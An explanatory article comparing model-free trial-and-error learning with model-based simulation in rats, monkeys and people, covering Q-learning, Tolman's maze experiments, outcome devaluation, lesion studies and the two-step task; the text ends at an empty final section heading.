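# Model-based simulation and counterfactual learning in animal brains, compared with model-free trial and error

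## What separates trial-and-error learning from simulating an outcome?

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two ways an animal can come to make good choices. In model-free learning, the animal learns how good an action is from the rewards that followed it, without representing what the action leads to. A rat learning this way turns left more often after a left turn has led to food. In model-based learning, the animal chooses or learns using an internal model, which is learned knowledge of how places, actions and rewards connect. The model lets it work out the results of actions it has not taken. Researchers call it simulation when the model represents a place or outcome that the animal is not currently experiencing.

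Psychologists agree that animals learn by trial and error, but they have argued for about a century over whether rats, monkeys and other animals also simulate outcomes. The argument has lasted because the two methods so often lead to the same behaviour. A rat that plans a route to food and a rat that repeats yesterday's successful turn both end up at the food. To tell the methods apart, an experimenter has to find a situation in which they lead to different choices. The everyday words "habit" and "planning" are too loose for this. Better definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn what to do from rewards.

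### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation an animal is in, such as standing at the junction of a maze. An action is something the animal can do there, such as turning left. The action leads to a next state and may bring a reward, a number representing how good the immediate result is. For a hungry rat, the reward can be the number of food pellets it gets. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), a review of research on deliberate and habitual choice, adds that this number depends on the animal's current needs, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

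Later rewards count for less. The discount, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a pellet one step away is worth 0.9 and a pellet two steps away is worth 0.81. The value of an action is the total reward that the animal can expect after taking it, with this discounting:

> r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the action, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, assuming the animal takes the best available action at every later step. An animal that had the correct value for every action in every state would not need foresight, because it could take the action with the highest value in each state. Trial-and-error learning and simulation differ in how they arrive at these values.

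### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard example of a model-free method. After taking action a in state s, the learner receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and changes one stored number:

> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action a′ in the new state. Discounting this value and adding r gives a new estimate of what the action just taken was worth. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between this new estimate and the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the stored value.

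According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), repeating this correction brings the numbers to the best possible values if the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, explores the states sufficiently and lowers α over time. The learner doesn't have to behave well in the meantime, because the update also works on experience produced by a different way of behaving. A model-free learner can therefore end up making excellent choices. But it uses the state s′ only on arrival, to look up a stored value, and it keeps no record that turning right leads to that place.

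### The one-step look-ahead

An internal model supplies that connection. It has two parts. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward that comes with the move. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* offers a simple case, in which action 1 in state 3 has a 40% chance of leading to state 4 and the move to state 4 brings a reward of 10. That possibility alone adds 4 to the value of action 1. The one-step look-ahead does the same sum for every state s′ that the action might lead to and adds up the results:

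> Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket contains the same two terms as in Q-learning, a reward and the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning gets them only after an event occurs, whereas the look-ahead takes them from the model and can therefore evaluate an action without the animal having to act.

To see further, the learner replaces max Q(s′, a′) with another look-ahead from s′, and continues until it reaches an end or stops early. Researchers call this tree search, because the possible futures branch, and call one simulated sequence of actions and results a rollout. Learning T takes no reward, so a rat can get all the experience it needs for that half of the model by wandering through an empty maze.

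### A rat in a T-maze

Suppose a rat runs a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm on each side. The left end holds 1 pellet and the right end is empty, and the rat has run both arms until its learned values have settled. Reaching an end is one step and eating there is the next. Eating at the left end is worth 1. Turning left at the junction brings no immediate reward, and the pellet one step later is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so the turn is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Turning right is worth 0.

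An experimenter now repeatedly carries the rat to the right end and feeds it 4 pellets there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of eating at that end climbs from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and eventually settles at 4. The experimenter then puts the rat back at the start.

| | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learner, before the feeding | 0.9 | 0 | left |
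| Model-free learner, after the feeding | 0.9 | 0 | left |
| Model-based learner, after the feeding | 0.9 | 3.6 | right |

Q-learning updates only the entry for the state and action that the rat has just experienced. The rat never turned right at the junction during the feeding, so the entry for that turn is still 0. The model-free learner has stored a value of 4 for the right end of the maze, but it cannot link the junction to that value. The model-based learner can, because its transition function links the right turn to the right end, and the look-ahead gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

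The model-free learner can still recover if it occasionally turns right by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for the right turn would rise to 0.36, then 0.68, then 0.98, so it would prefer the right turn after the third such run. Recovery takes longer in longer mazes. If one more state lies between the junction and the end, the first run updates only the state next to the food, and the junction value does not change until the second.

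Even if a real rat turned right straight away, that would not quite prove it had simulated the outcome. If the right end has a smell that reaches the junction, the rat may just be approaching a smell that the feeding made attractive. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) makes a similar argument more generally. In its learning model, things that lead to food become rewarding themselves. This is enough to produce behaviour that fits a published definition of flexible planning, although the model cannot simulate anything.

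### What each method costs

At the junction, a model-free learner compares two stored values, while a model-based learner has to compute them. That work grows quickly with distance. Ten forks in a row with two options each make 1,024 paths, and twenty forks make more than a million. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) notes that deep search takes memory and time, and is prone to error because in practice the searcher must skip some branches. *Planning in the brain*, a review of recordings and behaviour in several species, finds converging evidence that the brain limits its search, representing future states selectively, one after another and to a limited depth. The review concludes that current data can't settle the finer details of the algorithm.

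Simulating outcomes takes more work than trial-and-error learning but makes better use of experience. Daw and colleagues simulated both methods on a task in which a rat presses a lever and then enters a food tray to collect a pellet. The two systems began equally uncertain. Early in training, the model-based system was more certain of its values, because each observation immediately affects its estimates for every state, while in the model-free system the effect of a reward moves back only gradually towards earlier actions. After long training, the model-free system became more certain about the lever press, the action further from the food, but the model-based system remained more certain about entering the tray. The reversal at the lever depends on the assumption that every step of search adds some noise. A brain that searched without error would have little reason to rely on stored values,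 apart from speed.

Model-based learning is also more flexible, as the T-maze example showed. After a change in one part of the surroundings, a model-based learner needs only a little experience of that part, whereas a model-free learner has to relearn the values of the actions that lead there. However, according to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (2022), people tend to prefer model-free choice when mental resources are scarce or when accuracy earns them little.

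Some methods fall between trial-and-error learning and simulation, so a brain need not rely wholly on either. One is the successor representation, a stored forecast of which states will follow. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) explores such forecasts as a way to connect the two. Another is the Dyna algorithm, which uses a model to train stored values between choices.

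### Four abilities that discussions often run together

Simulating a future path means representing the states that a course of action would lead through before taking it. When a rat at a maze junction simulates turning right, its brain represents the right arm and then the end of that arm before the rat moves. This is hard to distinguish from memory if the rat has run the path before, because a memory of an earlier run would contain the same places in the same order.

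Suppose the experimenter lifts the rat out of the T-maze at the end of every run, so that it has never crossed the top of the T from the left end to the right. If its brain represents that crossing anyway, it has combined pieces of experience into a path the rat never took. This is better evidence of an internal model than representing a familiar path would be. But it is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because a brain might combine such pieces during sleep, when the animal isn't facing a choice.

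Learning from an unchosen outcome that is on display requires much less. An animal picks one of two covered dishes, the experimenter uncovers both, and the animal sees that the other dish held more. Next time it picks the other dish. Researchers call this fictive learning: a change in later choices in response to unchosen outcomes. A model-free learner can manage it by applying its usual correction a second time, to the option it passed over:

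> Q(unchosen) ← Q(unchosen) + α [ r(unchosen) − Q(unchosen) ]

No transition function appears here, and no simulation. The learner only has to treat a reward it saw like a reward it ate.

The hardest of the four is inferring the outcome of an unchosen option when the animal is never shown it. Suppose exactly one of a maze's two arms holds a pellet each day, and a rat finds the left arm empty. If it has learned the rule, it can conclude that the right arm held the pellet. Say both arms start with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The left arm drops to 0.4 whether or not the rat knows the rule. The right arm rises to 0.6 if the rat knows the rule and stays at 0.5 if it doesn't. The right arm now has the higher value in both cases, so the rat's next choice between the two can't show whether it made the inference. Adding a third arm with a steady value of 0.55 would distinguish the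 cases, because a rat that knew the rule would choose the right arm and one that didn't would choose the third.

### Reading places from the hippocampus

The evidence comes mainly from behaviour and from the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory for events and places. Researchers can record from many of its neurons while a rat runs, pauses or sleeps.

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Researchers find these cells by implanting electrodes in a rat, letting it forage in a box and marking where it was each time a neuron fired. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) shows one cell whose firing peaked at 8.3 spikes a second in its preferred spot. In an unfamiliar box, the cells quickly change their preferred spots and firing rates, so each environment has its own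 pattern. The activity of a large enough group of place cells lets researchers work out accurately where a moving animal is.

Decoding means inferring which place the brain is representing from the firing of many neurons. Researchers measure how fast each cell fires at every position on a track. They then divide the event of interest into slices of about 10 milliseconds and use the spikes in each slice to calculate how probable every position is. Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the left end and once a second at the right end, and cell B does the reverse. A slice with one spike from A and none from B makes the left end 20 times as probable as the right. Because this calculation returns a position even for meaningless firing, researchers check whether successive positions line up into a path, and whether they do so better than in at least 100 versions of the data with the cells' identities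 shuffled. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that some kinds of shuffle are more lenient than others, and suggest accepting only events that pass several kinds. For example, a shuffle that scatters one cell's spikes among different cells treats spikes as more independent than they are, so it probably lets too many events pass.

Theta sequences occur mainly while the animal moves, when the hippocampus shows a rhythm called theta, at 6 to 10 cycles a second, though some researchers put its upper limit at 12. A theta sequence is an ordered burst of place-cell firing within one cycle, so it lasts at most about a sixth of a second. It often represents a path through places ahead of the animal.

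When the rat pauses, rests or falls into slow-wave sleep, theta gives way to sharp-wave ripples. Each ripple is a burst of fast oscillation, at 140 to 250 cycles a second, on top of a slower wave, and lasts 40 to 120 milliseconds. Place cells fire far more during these bursts, so many researchers first detect the ripples, then decode the cells' activity during them.

Replay is a fast, ordered reactivation of place cells that represents a path while the animal is not running it. Most replay coincides with ripples. An event typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers the path about 20 times as fast as the rat did. The path can start at the animal's location or lie elsewhere, even in a different enclosure, and it can run backwards. On a straight track, most place cells respond to only one direction of travel, so running never produces the reversed sequence, and replay cannot be a plain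 recording of past activity. But a reversed path is still one the rat has run, and forward replay of a familiar track is as consistent with memory as with simulation.

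## Can animals use knowledge that reward never taught them?

Psychologists looked for internal models in rats decades before anyone recorded a place cell, using only behavioural evidence. In the 1930s and 1940s, many of them held a stimulus-response theory, in which learning strengthens the connections between what an animal perceives and what it does next. In most versions, only a reward can strengthen them. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard that couples incoming signals to outgoing movements. Model-free learning is a modern relative of this theory, and both imply that a rat should not learn its way through a maze that contains no reward.

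Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats learned much more than this. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts how his 1932 book on purposive behaviour made him the figurehead of the opposition. His students and colleagues spent the next two decades testing rats in mazes.

### Ten days in a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze once a day and counted each rat's wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, one never found food, and one found food only from day 11 onwards.

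The late-fed rats did as well as the always-fed rats on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, and then did slightly better, according to the caption to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, explains that if learning required reward, the always-fed rats should have improved steadily, the never-fed rats should have stayed bad, and the late-fed rats should have begun to improve only after day 11, at about the pace of the always-fed rats in their first few days. Tolman called the late-fed rats' learning latent, meaning that it did not show in their behaviour until they had a use for it.

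A model-free learner can learn little from one meal. Q-learning carries the effect of food back only one turn per run, so in a maze with ten junctions the value of the first turn would not change until the tenth rewarded run, on day 20.

The late-fed rats must have had something on day 11 that the always-fed rats lacked on day 1. Some faster model-free learners could improve overnight, because they record all the turns they have just made and credit all of them when food arrives. But if the rats learned this way, the always-fed rats should have improved just as fast after their first meal, and they took many days to get that good.

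Stimulus-response theorists had another explanation for these results. Clark Hull, at Yale, explained behaviour through unobserved variables, each tied to something measurable. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* lists them as habit strength, drive and incentive. On this account, small rewards such as getting out of the maze could have built the right habits in the unfed rats before day 11. The food would then have raised the incentive, leading the rats to act on those habits. The never-fed rats did make somewhat fewer errors as the days passed, which is consistent with this explanation.

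The reply has two weak points. Nobody measured the small rewards independently, so a theorist can assume whatever amount fits the results. And a stronger incentive should energise wrong turns as well as right ones, so the right turns must already have been the stronger habits before any food appeared. Accepting this means accepting much of Tolman's view, that the rats had learned the way through with almost nothing to gain from it.

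Still, the experiment proves less than its reputation suggests. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed two claims among their persistent errors: that latent learning shows unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behavioural theories cannot explain it. The result may also have a more mundane explanation. A rat that has spent ten days in a maze is probably calmer and less curious about dead ends than a newcomer, and this alone would reduce its errors once it had a reason to hurry.

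### Detours and shortcuts

Tolman brought the evidence together in his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He distinguished a strip map, which holds a single route to the goal, from a comprehensive map, which covers a wider area and lets a rat choose another route if one is blocked. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was reopening an old dispute among behaviourists, not starting a new cognitive psychology, as psychologists often remember it.

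The detour test, another experiment by Tolman and Honzik, comes closest to the definitions used here. Three routes of different lengths led to the food. The short and medium routes shared a final stretch that the long route bypassed. If the food was 2, 4 and 8 steps away, then with a discount of 0.9 per step the routes would have values of about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, and the rat would normally take the short one. The experimenters then blocked the shared stretch. The rat ran into the block and went back to the fork.

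A model-free learner now lowers the value of the short route and picks the route with the next highest stored value, the medium route at 0.66, where it runs into the same block. A model-based learner can work out that both routes pass through the blocked stretch, so it takes the long route, as most of the rats did.

The detour test requires more of a rat than latent learning does. The successor representation, a stored forecast of which states will follow, could explain the late-fed rats, since they could have learned the forecast while wandering and needed only to add the food at the end. It would fail the detour test, because a forecast learned while the passage was open would still have the medium route leading to food. Critics have questioned the detour experiment's method as well, as Duvelle and Grieves (2026) mention in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*.

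Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish published a famous shortcut test in 1946. Rats learned to cross a round platform and follow a winding path to food. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food. The experimenters then blocked the old path and added 18 new ones that fanned out from the platform, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose that path, compared with about 8% expected from random choice among the 12 paths that counted.

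All of the rats tried the blocked path first, and they took about three and a half minutes on average to settle on a new one, so they did not look as if they were following a mental map. The scoring was also odd, because the experimenters did not count choices of the six leftmost paths, which pointed away from the food, and gave any rat that chose one of them a second choice.

Duvelle and Grieves collected every published version of Tolman's shortcut experiment, a total of 47 experiments from 13 studies, on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred the paths right next to the original one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. The experiments also give little support to the suspicion that Tolman's rats were simply running towards the lamp, since only people followed the light reliably.

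This experiment is therefore poor evidence that rats infer new routes. But the failures are also weak evidence against internal models, for two reasons. First, choosing a path seems to be a poor measure of what the chooser knows. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, ran people through a virtual version and asked them afterwards to point to the goal. The group that took the shortcut most often pointed no more accurately than the others. Second, the shortcut test requires knowledge that a transition function, the kind of model used in one-step look-ahead, does not contain. A transition function records where each action leads, and the rat had never taken any of the 18 paths. To pick the right one, it would need a sense of distance and direction across ground it had never covered. A rat without that sense could still plan well over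 familiar ground.

### Making the reward worthless

Maze experiments are hard to interpret because rats can use so many cues. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a cleaner, three-stage test using a lever, two kinds of food pellet and a drug that makes rats feel sick.

1. Training. The rat presses a lever and earns one kind of pellet. Pellets of the other kind arrive now and then whatever the rat does.
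2. Devaluation. With the lever out of reach, the rat eats one of the two kinds and then gets an injection that makes it ill. After a few rounds it refuses that kind. For half the rats this is the pellet that the lever used to earn, and for the other half it is the free one.
3. Test. The lever comes back, but no pellets of either kind arrive.

The rats that had gone off the lever's own pellet pressed less than the rats that had gone off the free one.

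Experimenters withhold pellets during the test because even a trial-and-error learner would press less after pressing and receiving a pellet it now found disgusting. Suppose that, for such a learner, the value of pressing is 1 after training and the learning rate is 0.1. The devaluation stage cannot change this value, because the rat never presses during it. In the test, no press is rewarded, so the value falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, in the same way for both groups. This learning can explain why all the rats slow down during the test, but not why one group presses less than the other.

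A model-based learner can solve this easily because it knows that the lever produces this kind of pellet and that this kind of pellet is now bad, and it combines the two facts when the lever appears. The free pellets rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that sickness makes a rat sluggish or averse to the whole box, because both groups were sick equally often and had eaten both foods in the box.

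This procedure, called outcome devaluation, is probably the best purely behavioural evidence that a rat can use knowledge that reward did not teach it. However, it shows little about whether rats can search through long sequences of actions, because the lever is only a step or two from the food. A rat using a successor representation would also pass the test. And the rat may not be thinking about its own action at all. The sight of the lever may instead remind it of the pellet and put it off going near.

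### Habits after long training

The same test can also show when an animal is not looking ahead. If the rat keeps pressing at the old rate for food it no longer wants, its pressing no longer depends on the outcome. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual, and they call behaviour that changes with the current value of its outcome goal-directed.

Daw's lecture slides, *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, show results that Peter Holland published in 2004. After moderate training, rats pressed much less for a devalued food than for one they still liked, but after extensive training the difference disappeared. Daw compares this to the way people's actions become automatic with repetition.

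This shift from goal to habit became one of the standard findings in the field, but it has been hard to reproduce. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments, all of which failed to produce habits in people through long training. Rats do not always make the shift either. When they learn to press two levers for different foods, they often stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train.

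Part of the trouble is that researchers infer a habit when rats press equally for the devalued food and the other food. Rats may also appear to do this if the devaluation did not take, or if the experimenter tested too few of them to detect a small gap. The failures matter for the claim that repetition turns planning into habit, but they don't weaken the evidence for model-based learning. If anything, they make outcome sensitivity look more robust than the textbooks suggest.

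### Damage that removes one kind of control

Lesion experiments are stronger evidence that habits exist, because a small lesion can make a habit appear or prevent one from forming. These experiments focus on the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives signals from most of the cortex. Daw's slides summarise two experiments by Henry Yin and colleagues, from 2004 and 2005, on neighbouring parts of the striatum.

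| Rats | Training | Less pressing for devalued food? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Moderate | Yes |
| Intact | Extensive | No |
| Damage to the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum | Extensive | Yes |
| Damage to the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum | Moderate | No |

The dorsolateral result is the more convincing of the two. Brain damage can make an animal fail a test for many uninteresting reasons, such as confusion or an inability to remember which food made it ill. It is much harder to see how general impairment could let a rat pass a test that intact rats fail. The natural interpretation is that the dorsolateral striatum supports the habit, and that without it the rat still takes the outcome into account.

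In monkeys, researchers have looked for the matching division in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, compared macaques with damage to either the orbital part, which lies above the eyes, or the ventrolateral part, on the lower side. The monkeys learned 60 pairs of pictures on a touchscreen. One picture in each pair brought food, half a peanut in 30 pairs and an M&M in the other 30. The experimenters then let a monkey eat as much as it liked of one food, and offered it choices between peanut pictures and M&M pictures.

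An intact monkey full of peanuts switches to M&M pictures. Baxter and colleagues scored the size of this switch by adding the drops in the monkey's choices of each food's pictures when it was full of that food. In their example, a monkey normally picks 18 peanut pictures and 12 M&M pictures out of 30. It picks only 5 peanut pictures when full of peanuts and only 7 M&M pictures when full of M&Ms, so its score is (18 − 5) + (12 − 7) = 18. Monkeys with ventrolateral damage switched about as much as intact monkeys. Every monkey with orbital damage scored lower than every monkey in the other two groups.

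A second task gave the opposite result. To earn food as quickly as possible, the monkeys had to pick one class of picture four times in a row and then the other class once. Ventrolateral damage impaired their performance, but orbital damage did not. So the orbital monkeys' trouble with devaluation was not just a general effect of prefrontal damage.

Only three monkeys had orbital damage, and only three with ventrolateral damage gave usable devaluation scores, one of which had served earlier as an intact control. Unlike Adams and Dickinson's rats, the monkeys received food during the test, so they could in principle have learned from it. This is unlikely because each rewarded picture appeared only once in a test session, so a monkey could not learn from an earlier choice of that picture that day. The monkeys also avoided the unwanted food no more at the end of a session than at the start.

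### Which system gets control

If the brain contains both kinds of learner, it needs a way to choose between them. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that each system estimates an action's value along with a variance, which measures how far off that estimate might be. Under their proposal, the animal acts on the estimate with the smaller variance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a habit. Suppose that after n rewarded presses the model-free variance is 1/n and the model-based variance is 0.2/n + 0.01. The first term is smaller than 1/n because the model-based system learns faster, and the fixed 0.01 is the noise of searching.

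| Rewarded presses | Model-free variance | Model-based variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | model-based |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | tie |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.011 | model-free |

A rat trained for 20 presses will stop working for food it dislikes, but a rat trained for 200 will keep pressing.

The proposal's single rule implies that if damage removes one system, the other takes over at any stage of training, which fits the results from Yin's rats. The rule also suggests why rats with two levers and two foods stay sensitive for longer. They have more values to learn and less experience of each, so the model-free system's estimates take longer to become reliable.

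Mehdi Keramati and colleagues suggested a different rule in 2011. Looking ahead takes time, so an animal should do it only when the better choice it might lead to is worth the delay, which is rarely true of a well-practised action in a stable setting. In his slides, Daw credits this kind of trade-off with explaining many of the factors that affect habits in rodents. The first rule depends on how reliable the animal's estimates are and the second on time, but both predict that long training should produce habits. The overtraining experiments therefore can't decide between them, and the failures to reproduce the shift are a problem for both. Part of the explanation may be that searching one step ahead to a familiar pellet is nearly noiseless, as in the invented 0.01, and nearly instant, which would give a rat little reason to stop searching under either rule.

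## How can a test tell planning from a well-tuned habit?

Outcome devaluation, which makes a rat stop wanting the food it earned by pressing a lever, yields only a few informative choices per animal. Researchers recording from neurons need to contrast habit with planning hundreds of times a day. The two-step task lets them do this by continually changing the rewards and occasionally making a choice lead somewhere it usually doesn't.

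### One rare trial

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with human volunteers. Each trial began with a choice between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, whose chances of paying money drifted between 25% and 75%.

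Most animal versions are simpler. The animal first chooses A or B. Choice A leads to state a on 80% of trials and to state b on 20%, and choice B does the reverse. In each of these states, the animal can take only one action, which is rewarded with a probability that changes over time.

Suppose an animal values all four at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5. It chooses A, a rare transition takes it to b, and it finds a reward of 1 there.

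A model-free learner credits the action. Its value for A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so it chooses A again. A model-based learner credits the place. Its value for state b rises to 0.75, and it then looks ahead from each choice (leaving out discounting, which affects both equally):

> Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55
>
> Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

It switches to B, the usual way to b, although choosing A has just paid off. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

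| What happened after the last choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

Only the rare transitions separate the two learners. Experimenters therefore ask whether a rare transition reverses the effect of reward on the next choice.

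The 17 volunteers, who did about 200 trials each, behaved as if they combined the two methods. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, but less so after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blended the methods, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. People differed a good deal, and only 10 of the 17 showed the planner's reversal.

A failure to show the reversal is weak evidence that a subject can't plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a study of patients with frontal brain damage, used a variant of the task and found no model-based planning even in the healthy comparison groups. One reason may be that planning earns little or no extra reward. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated the original task and found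 that a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials, a model-free learner on 55.8% and a learner choosing at random on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found little benefit from planning in its own simulations.

People may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained the task to them. Animals get no such explanation, so the simplified version gives them a reason to plan: one second-stage state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap occasionally. In simulations of this version, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

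### Rats, and what silencing their brains showed

Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody published a rat version of the task in 2017 and used it again in 2022. A rat starts a trial by poking its nose into a central port, then pokes one of two choice ports. A sound signals which of two outcome ports has opened, and the rat goes there for a possible drop of water. Each choice port opens its usual outcome port 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time, and these odds never change. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap odds at unpredictable times.

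Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, trained 19 rats, and all of them showed the pattern expected of a planner. Adding a model-free component to their model of the rats' choices did not improve its predictions. *Deliberation and procedural automation on a two-step task for rats*, which kept a real choice at the second step, instead found that a mixture of planning and model-free learning best explained the rats' behavior.

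According to the review *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, rats in the 2017 experiment relied less on model-based learning when the experimenters used the drug muscimol to silence either the dorsal (upper) hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left the rats' other habits of choice, such as their tendency to repeat choices, about as strong as before, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the drop in model-based learning.

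But the brain could need a region for planning without doing the planning there. The later study addressed this possibility for the orbitofrontal cortex. A planner on this task chooses by comparing the values of the choice ports, and learns by comparing the value of an outcome port with the water it finds there. Most tasks don't separate these two sets of values, because the animal learns about the same thing it chose.

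Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. The firing of 36% tracked the expected value of the outcome port, while only 7% tracked the difference in value between the choice ports and 13% tracked the value of the port the rat had chosen. In nine other rats, they used light to silence the region for part of a trial. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port weakened the planning pattern on the next trial, but silencing it between then and the next choice had no detectable effect.

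A finer analysis showed that the reward on the silenced trial influenced the rats' next choice as usual, but the outcomes of the two trials before it counted for less. This is what should happen if the brain loses the old value during an update. The old value is a running summary of earlier outcomes, so an update without it reflects only the newest reward. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to supply expected value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. This may not hold for every kind of choice, since studies found that disturbing the region disturbed the choice itself when monkeys and mice chose between drinks of different flavours.

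The result also affects how to interpret the hippocampal experiment. Silencing a region that supports learning can lower a rat's planning score even if the rat can still look ahead. Silencing the hippocampus for a whole session therefore can't show whether it impaired planning or learning.

Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in the Hippocampus*, recorded 15,361 active units in four rats doing the task. Between trials, the activity tended to represent the choice that a planner would make next. After a rewarded rare transition, for example, it tended to represent the choice port that the rat had not used. This shows that the hippocampus carries information useful for planning before the next choice, though any learner about to switch ports might show the same activity.

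Monkeys also seem to mix methods. *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (Miranda, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2020) uses "model-sensitive" for the part of the monkeys' behaviour that depended on the structure of the task. The term is careful, because an animal can be sensitive to structure without simulating anything. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports signals of both kinds of learning in the prefrontal cortex and striatum of macaques.

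### Habits that pass the test

The changes that make planning worthwhile also make it easier for a learner that doesn't plan to look like one that does. Akam and colleagues ran a plain model-free learner on the simplified task, and it showed the same pattern as a planner even though its update ignored the transitions.

The explanation is the learner's preference before the trial. A planner repeats its choice when a common transition leads to a reward or a rare one leads to no reward. If state a currently pays 80% of the time and state b 20%, then A is the correct choice, and the chance of one of these two combinations is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 80% after A but only 20% after B. A learner is most likely to choose correctly when it already strongly prefers the correct action, and a strong preference usually survives one more trial. Repeated choices therefore cluster after these combinations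 whether or not the learner noticed the transition.

Experimenters can correct this problem by adding a term to the statistical analysis that records whether each choice was correct at the time. In the simulations, the added term removed the false sign of planning from the model-free learner but kept the true sign in the planner.

A cleverer habit is harder to catch. The same authors simulated a learner that treats the end of one trial as a signal for the next choice, much as a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on. Ordinary model-free learning gave it four rules:

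- after a reward in a, choose A;
- after a reward in b, choose B;
- after no reward in a, choose B;
- after no reward in b, choose A.

If this learner chooses A, reaches b by a rare transition and finds a reward, it chooses B next. Its choices match the model-based column of the table in every row, although it doesn't represent where either action leads. An experimenter can still distinguish it from a planner by checking the effect of earlier trials. Only the latest trial affects this learner's choice, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually.

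This check also fails to catch a third learner. It assumes that there are always two possible hidden states, "a is good" or "b is good", and updates its belief about which one holds after each outcome. If it starts undecided and finds a reward in b, the probability that b is good rises to 0.8, because a good port gives a reward four times as often as a bad one. Allowing a 2% chance that the good and bad ports swap before the next trial lowers this to 0.79, and a second reward in b raises it to 0.94. The learner then follows a fixed rule of choosing B if b is probably good.

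The hidden-state learner accumulates evidence over several trials, so the influence of past outcomes fades gradually, as it does for a planner. It also earned about as much reward as the planner. It represents something about its surroundings, which Akam and his co-authors call a form of world model. But it never predicts the next state from an action, so it isn't model-based by the definition used here.

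Long training makes this kind of habit more likely, because an animal has to experience many swaps before it can learn the rule. Animals in these experiments train for weeks, while the human volunteers did a couple of hundred trials. People who trained on the original task for much longer kept the planner's pattern of choices even while doing a demanding second task, as one would expect if the pattern had become automatic. Miller's rats had long training with fixed transitions, so their behaviour alone can't rule out that they had learned such a rule.

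### Reversing the transitions

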